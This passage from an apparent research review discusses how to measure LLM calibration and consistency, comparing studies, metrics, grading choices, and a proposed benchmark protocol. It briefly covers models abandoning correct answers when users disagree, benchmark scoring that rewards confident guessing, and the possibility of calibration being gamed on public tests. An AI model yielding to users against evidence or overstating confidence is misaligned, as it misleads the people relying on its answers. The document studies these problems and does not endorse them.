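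To measure how often a model yields to a user, an evaluator can let the model answer, have the user disagree, and count how often the answer changes. The test needs a control in which the user only asks the model to reconsider, because this request alone can change many answers. When Huang and colleagues had models re-evaluate their own answers in a second turn, the chat version of Llama-3-8B kept 81.4% of its correct answers, while the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 1.9%. If 30% of correct answers change after a user disagrees and 10% change after a neutral request, the user's view accounts for 20 percentage points.

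The evaluator should count changes from wrong to right separately, since an objection from a user who knows the subject is a good reason to reconsider. Running this test on each public stage of *Tulu 3* or *Olmo 3* would show at which stages of post-training the model becomes more likely to yield to the user.

### Current models on repeated questions

Two recent benchmarks ask current systems the same questions repeatedly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded the responses to 22 questions by hand, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria, including consistency over time and across wordings. Many answers were reliable, and consistency clearly failed in only a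 handful of cases.

With 22 questions, the benchmark cannot give a precise failure rate. The right answer may also change when questions are repeated daily, which is not a problem when taking ten samples in one minute. Full Fact found chatbots that presented outdated policies or figures as current, and such a chatbot could be perfectly consistent because it kept giving the old answer. A test that runs for weeks therefore needs an answer key that shows the dates when each answer was correct.

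*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger benchmark from Google DeepMind that covers easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The researchers wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants and tested 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

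These scores combine consistency with accuracy, so a model that always answers Sydney would get zero. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The five best models also solved every family at least once, so they seem able to solve them all, but not reliably. Across the benchmark, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

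The failure rates don't represent easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it in four attempts. This removed the questions that those models always got right. The scores also measure only whether answers are correct. Asking for confidence on every attempt would show whether models report lower confidence on the questions they sometimes get wrong. If they do, a user could treat low confidence as a sign to ask again.

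## What a shared benchmark has to fix

Readers cannot identify the best calibration method by looking for the lowest published ECE, because studies differ in almost everything that affects ECE. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) combines a systematic review with experiments on six methods. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tests whether adding wrong options to a question improves calibration. The table lists one result from each of these papers and three from studies described earlier.

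| Study and change tested | Starting model | Confidence signal | Questions and grading | Binning | Data for tuning | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues: fine-tuning on graded questions | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, after DPO | Option probability | Multiple choice, matching letter | 10 bins | 3,000 questions from the same benchmarks | 0.195 → 0.024 |
| Abbasli and colleagues: Platt scaling | Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | Token probability | TriviaQA, word overlap with the reference | 10 bins | 12,000 TriviaQA questions | 0.046 → 0.013 |
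| Chhikara: added wrong options | Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | Verbalized | TriviaQA, verdict from GPT-4o-mini | 10 bins | None | 0.153 → 0.101 |
| Wu and colleagues: Brier reward instead of a correctness reward | Qwen3-4B | Verbalized | 100 hard mathematics problems, known answers | Smoothed | Mathematics problems | 0.560 → 0.177 |
| Kim and Kang: token probability instead of verbalized | Five chat models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Both | Four question sets, lenient text match | 10 bins | None | 0.433 → 0.308 |

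These results don't show which method is better, although Platt scaling has the lowest final error and the Brier reward has the largest fall in error. Even the two rows with the same model and question set had very different errors before correction, 0.046 and 0.153.

Grading is one likely reason. In Chhikara's test, GPT-4o-mini graded Llama's TriviaQA answers and accepted 75% of them. Abbasli and colleagues graded answers using BLEU, a measure of word overlap designed for translation, with a threshold of 0.3. Llama's average BLEU was 0.041, so at most 14% of its answers can have reached the threshold. Yet after Platt scaling, the Brier score was 0.249 with almost no calibration error, which implies that roughly half the answers were counted as correct. The paper also mentions exact match, and it is unclear which grading method was used for the calibration scores.

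Kim and Kang used the same answers throughout and measured how much each such choice shifted the difference in ECE between verbalized and token-probability confidence. Changing the text before the answer shifted it by 0.287 on average, and switching from a lenient text match to exact match shifted it by 0.181. Changing the rule for combining token probabilities shifted it by 0.054, and changing the ECE estimator shifted it by at most 0.027.

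These effects also depend on each other. Changing the grading rule moved the difference between the two methods' errors by 0.181 when the evaluator read token probabilities after a bare question, but by only 0.005 when the evaluator read them after the prompt that produced the answer. Exact match lowered measured accuracy by about 11 points. After a bare question, token-probability confidence was usually below accuracy and verbalized confidence above it, so lower accuracy reduced the token-probability error and increased the verbalized error. After the original prompt, both were above accuracy, and both errors grew by about the same amount.

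Even "calibration error" can refer to different formulas. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard questions, reports a root-mean-square version, which *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as

$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}$$

Root-mean-square calibration error gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does. If the gap is 1 percentage point for half of a model's answers and 26 points for the other half, its ECE is 0.135 but its root-mean-square error is 0.184.

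### Earlier attempts at common ground

Abbasli and colleagues tested five chat models and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They fixed the questions, the split between training and test data, and the measures: ECE with ten bins, smoothed ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. All six models were finished releases, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of RLHF. It also didn't cover groups or rewordings.

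Some of the results need checking before anyone builds on them. On TriviaQA, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.232 for GPT-4 and from 0.090 to 0.232 for GPT-4o. A curve fitted to thousands of similar questions should not do that, so the fitting and test data may have differed. On TruthfulQA, temperature scaling lowered Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.241 to 0.057, but after scaling the Brier score was 0.007 and the AUROC 0.554. With outcomes coded 0 and 1, both can be true only if almost all the answers were marked right or almost all were marked wrong, and a test like that reveals very little about confidence.

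In the verbalized method, models output a confidence phrase, and a fixed table converted "high" to 70% and "very high" to 100%. If a model is right 90% of the time when it outputs "very high", the conversion alone gives it an error of 10 points.

Chhikara's comparison covers nine models and three sets of factual questions: 4,326 from SimpleQA, 2,922 from FaVIQ and 1,000 from TriviaQA. Each model first answered freely, then chose among the right answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. The prompts, bins and judge were the same for every model. A human check of the judge found good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.82).

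Adding options lowered ECE dramatically on the hardest set, SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83% → 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% → 45% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 81% |

Average confidence, estimated as before by adding ECE to accuracy, fell only 3 to 4 points, so about nine tenths of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy. The answer options made the questions easier, since a random guess among four is right a quarter of the time. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were already right about 90% of the time, the options slightly raised their ECE.

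Chhikara attributes some differences between models to RLHF, for example by comparing GPT-4o-mini and small Llama models with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model described as SFT-only. These models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The study reports neither a proper score nor AUROC.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, came closer to the right design but did not measure calibration. They trained the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B separately with four methods, using a shared mix of general and safety data. The methods were PPO with a reward model, DPO, KTO (which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss). They then compared factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity on data like the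 training set and on other data.

Janiak and colleagues could have tested calibration without much extra work, because they had already sampled 16 responses per prompt to measure diversity. That is enough to compute self-consistency on questions with short answers. They would have needed questions with known answers, though, because their factuality verdicts were not suitable. A Llama model judged whether each response was at least as good as a reference answer, and it agreed with human annotators on factuality only 78% of the time.

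### What developers publish

Developers have the base versions of their models, so they could supply before-and-after figures that outsiders can't obtain. OpenAI did so for GPT-4. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the nine recent reports they checked, although all nine give results for dozens of capability and safety tests. The reports cover GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The researchers offer the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The review doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

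Some developers publish a net score for factual questions, which usually subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. A model with 60% right and 20% wrong scores 40, the same as one with 50% right and 10% wrong. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. A model scores higher if it declines when it would probably be wrong, but the score doesn't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

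Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that reviewers treat a missing score as a methodological gap. Most benchmarks in these reports already grade each answer as right or wrong, so calculating the score would only require adding a confidence for each answer. The proposal is sensible, but reporting these scores would repeat the problems in the first table unless everyone measured confidence the same way.

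### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

On most benchmarks, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so guessing always has a higher expected score than declining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this scoring affects the models themselves, because developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms.

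Their remedy is the scoring rule that Wu and colleagues turned into a training reward. Each wrong answer incurs a penalty $L$, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t = L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for $L = 3$ and 90% for $L = 9$. Giving credit $t$ for declining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. Exams have long used such penalties. The new element is an "open rubric", in which the question states how the evaluator will score errors, so the model can adapt to the stakes.

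Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a simple check to four models: generate two responses, ask the same model whether they agree, and decline to answer if they don't. The following shares come from the published scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1, when the question did not mention scoring:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
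|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank every model lower for using it. With a penalty of 1, every model scored higher with the check.

Explaining the scoring rule in the question also helped by itself, raising GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models did not adapt enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. These scores reveal overconfidence without requiring the models to state their confidence as a number.

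With an open rubric, the check improved scores even with no penalty, but this test used a different procedure. Declining is never worthwhile without a penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two responses instead. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so questions without one are more realistic.

A single penalty tests a model's confidence at only one threshold. With $t = 75\%$, a model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, and its score is the same whether it believes the chance is 80% or 99%. Several penalties test several thresholds, and a Brier score covers all thresholds, as the link between threshold games and the RLCR reward shows. Penalties are therefore better suited to scoring the main leaderboard than to comparing calibration methods.

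### A protocol for comparing methods

A benchmark could make results comparable by fixing the following:

1. **Starting point.** Every method starts from one base checkpoint and one SFT version of it. Evaluators test both, so that they can separate damage from SFT from damage by later training.
2. **Training arms.** An RLHF arm uses a reward model fitted to human preferences, and a DPO arm uses the same preference pairs. RLVR and confidence-reward arms share one set of questions with known answers. Another arm receives more SFT, to show what extra training does without any reward.
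3. **Compute.** The arms get equal compute, not equal numbers of steps. PPO and GRPO generate new responses during training and DPO doesn't, so a step costs different amounts.
4. **Simple corrections.** Every arm is also scored after temperature and Platt scaling. A new method should beat these, not just the uncorrected model.
5. **Confidence signals.** Evaluators record token probabilities, verbalized confidence, self-judgment and agreement among samples for the same answers. They publish the full prompt, the chat template and the rule for combining token probabilities.
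6. **Data.** Separate questions serve for training, for fitting corrections and choosing settings, and for the final test. The test also includes at least one task missing from the other two sets.
7. **Measures.** Each result includes accuracy, the signed gap, ECE with its estimator, the Brier score and AUROC, plus a version that controls for accuracy.
8. **Groups and wording.** Evaluators choose the groups before seeing the results, report the error in each one, and ask every question in several wordings.
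9. **Repeated runs.** Each arm is trained several times with different random seeds, and every difference between arms comes with a 95% interval.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) illustrates why a shared benchmark should include simple corrections and new tasks. It compared two recent Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about the fine-tuned weights, with ordinary fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling. On test questions similar to the training data, temperature scaling was very competitive for every size of Qwen3 model. A benchmark limited to such questions couldn't show whether the Bayesian methods are worth the added complexity.

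Intervals also have to include the variation between training runs. Janiak and colleagues resampled prompts, which shows how much a result depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it would change if the model were trained again. With three runs for each of the five trained arms in the list, the benchmark needs 15 trained models. That seems feasible for a model with 8 billion parameters, but probably only the developers could do it for a frontier model.

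The prompt should suit the intended use. If the model will use token probabilities to decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading them after the prompt that produced that answer. They also found that a correction fitted after one prompt does not carry over to another, so a benchmark has to fit each correction under the prompt it tests.

### How many answers each group needs

Suppose a model is about 80% accurate and an evaluator wants to know whether accuracy differs between two groups, each with $n$ answers to different questions. The 95% margin for the difference is

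$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

A margin of 0.05 requires $n \approx 490$ answers per group. With fewer, a measured gap of 5 points lies within the margin and could easily be due to chance. With 100 per group, the margin is 11 points.

The figure of 490 answers per group is a minimum. If the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, and a test of this size will miss it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,000 answers per group. Testing many groups raises the requirement again, because 20 comparisons at the 95% level produce one false alarm on average even if no real gaps exist. Dividing the allowed error rate by 20 corrects for this but raises the minimum from 490 to about 1,170.

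Comparing two methods on the same questions takes fewer answers than giving each method different questions, because both methods get many of the same questions right or wrong. If exactly one method is right on 10% of the questions, about 150 questions are enough for a 5-point difference in accuracy to exceed its margin of error.

Estimating ECE takes much more data than estimating accuracy. If 490 answers fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has 49, and the accuracy of a bin near 80% has a margin of error of 11 points. For small groups, the signed gap and the Brier score are therefore more dependable than ECE. A benchmark with 20 languages and 1,000 questions in each would need 20,000 graded answers per model, before any rewordings or repeated runs.

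### The case against a single benchmark

Developers can train for any public test, and calibration is especially easy to improve this way. Fitting a Platt curve to the public questions would lower a model's ECE on them without making its confidence more reliable elsewhere. ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep their 200 questions private for this kind of reason, but outsiders then can't check the answer key. Developers could also state when they built a test when they report calibration results on it. OpenAI added a similar clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, identifying which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training.

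Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, offer a more technical defense. They wrote rules for three simulated worlds, about peer review, an AI that may be leaking a secret, and companies that may default on their debts. A program draws the facts of each case, works out the outcome and writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. Because the researchers know the rules, they can calculate the exact probability $p^*$ of the outcome given the memo. They compare it with a model's reported probability $q$ using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

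$$p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{q} + (1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}$$

This penalty is zero only if $q = p^*$. For a paper with an 86% chance of acceptance, the penalty for reporting 95% is 0.059, whether or not the simulated reviewers accept it.

Looking up the recorded outcomes doesn't help under this scoring. Suppose the more likely outcome has a true probability of 76.5% in each of many cases. An agent that copies the recorded outcomes matches them with 100% accuracy, but its expected accuracy against the true probabilities is only 0.765² + 0.235² = 64%, below the 76.5% it would get by always choosing the more likely outcome. The limitation is that predicting an uncertain event differs from judging whether one's own answer is right, so a model could be good at estimating defaults and still be sure of a false birthplace.

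Calibration also depends on the task, so one overall score can mislead. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on the easiest. Suppose a model is 25 points overconfident on hard questions and 5 points underconfident on easy ones. Its overall signed gap is +10 points if the questions are split equally, and zero if five sixths of them are easy. Rankings depend on the task too. In *ProbabilityBench*, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities for peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 gave the most accurate ones in the other two worlds.

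A shared benchmark should standardize the protocol rather than the questions. A hospital, a software company and a translation service could each test their own tasks with the same signals, measures and data splits. They would rank the methods differently, but would know that the tasks caused the difference. A shared set of questions would still be useful for checking that two laboratories get the same result from the same model.

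Open answers raise a harder problem because evaluators may disagree about what counts as correct. Exact match rejects many correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) holds the answers and predictions fixed and examines how grading errors affect which calibration rule looks best. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the disagreement. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the same judge model can reach different verdicts when its prompt changes.

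One remedy is to use several judges and test whether the conclusions hold when only unanimous verdicts count. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) did this for 13 models that evaluated their own answers. In the full data, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct self-evaluations than for incorrect ones. With only unanimous verdicts, the difference was 0.008. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same, but the average of the study's main score rose from 0.073 to 0.320. Rankings may therefore be comparable across grading rules even when the scores are not.

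Keeping only unanimous verdicts also removes the answers that are hardest to judge, which may be where users most need reliable confidence estimates. A benchmark could report results with and without the disputed answers, and have people grade a sample of the disputed ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that research on open answers should proceed alongside reporting on tasks with clear answers, without delaying it. That seems right, since multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding benchmarks already provide the verdicts a first version would need.
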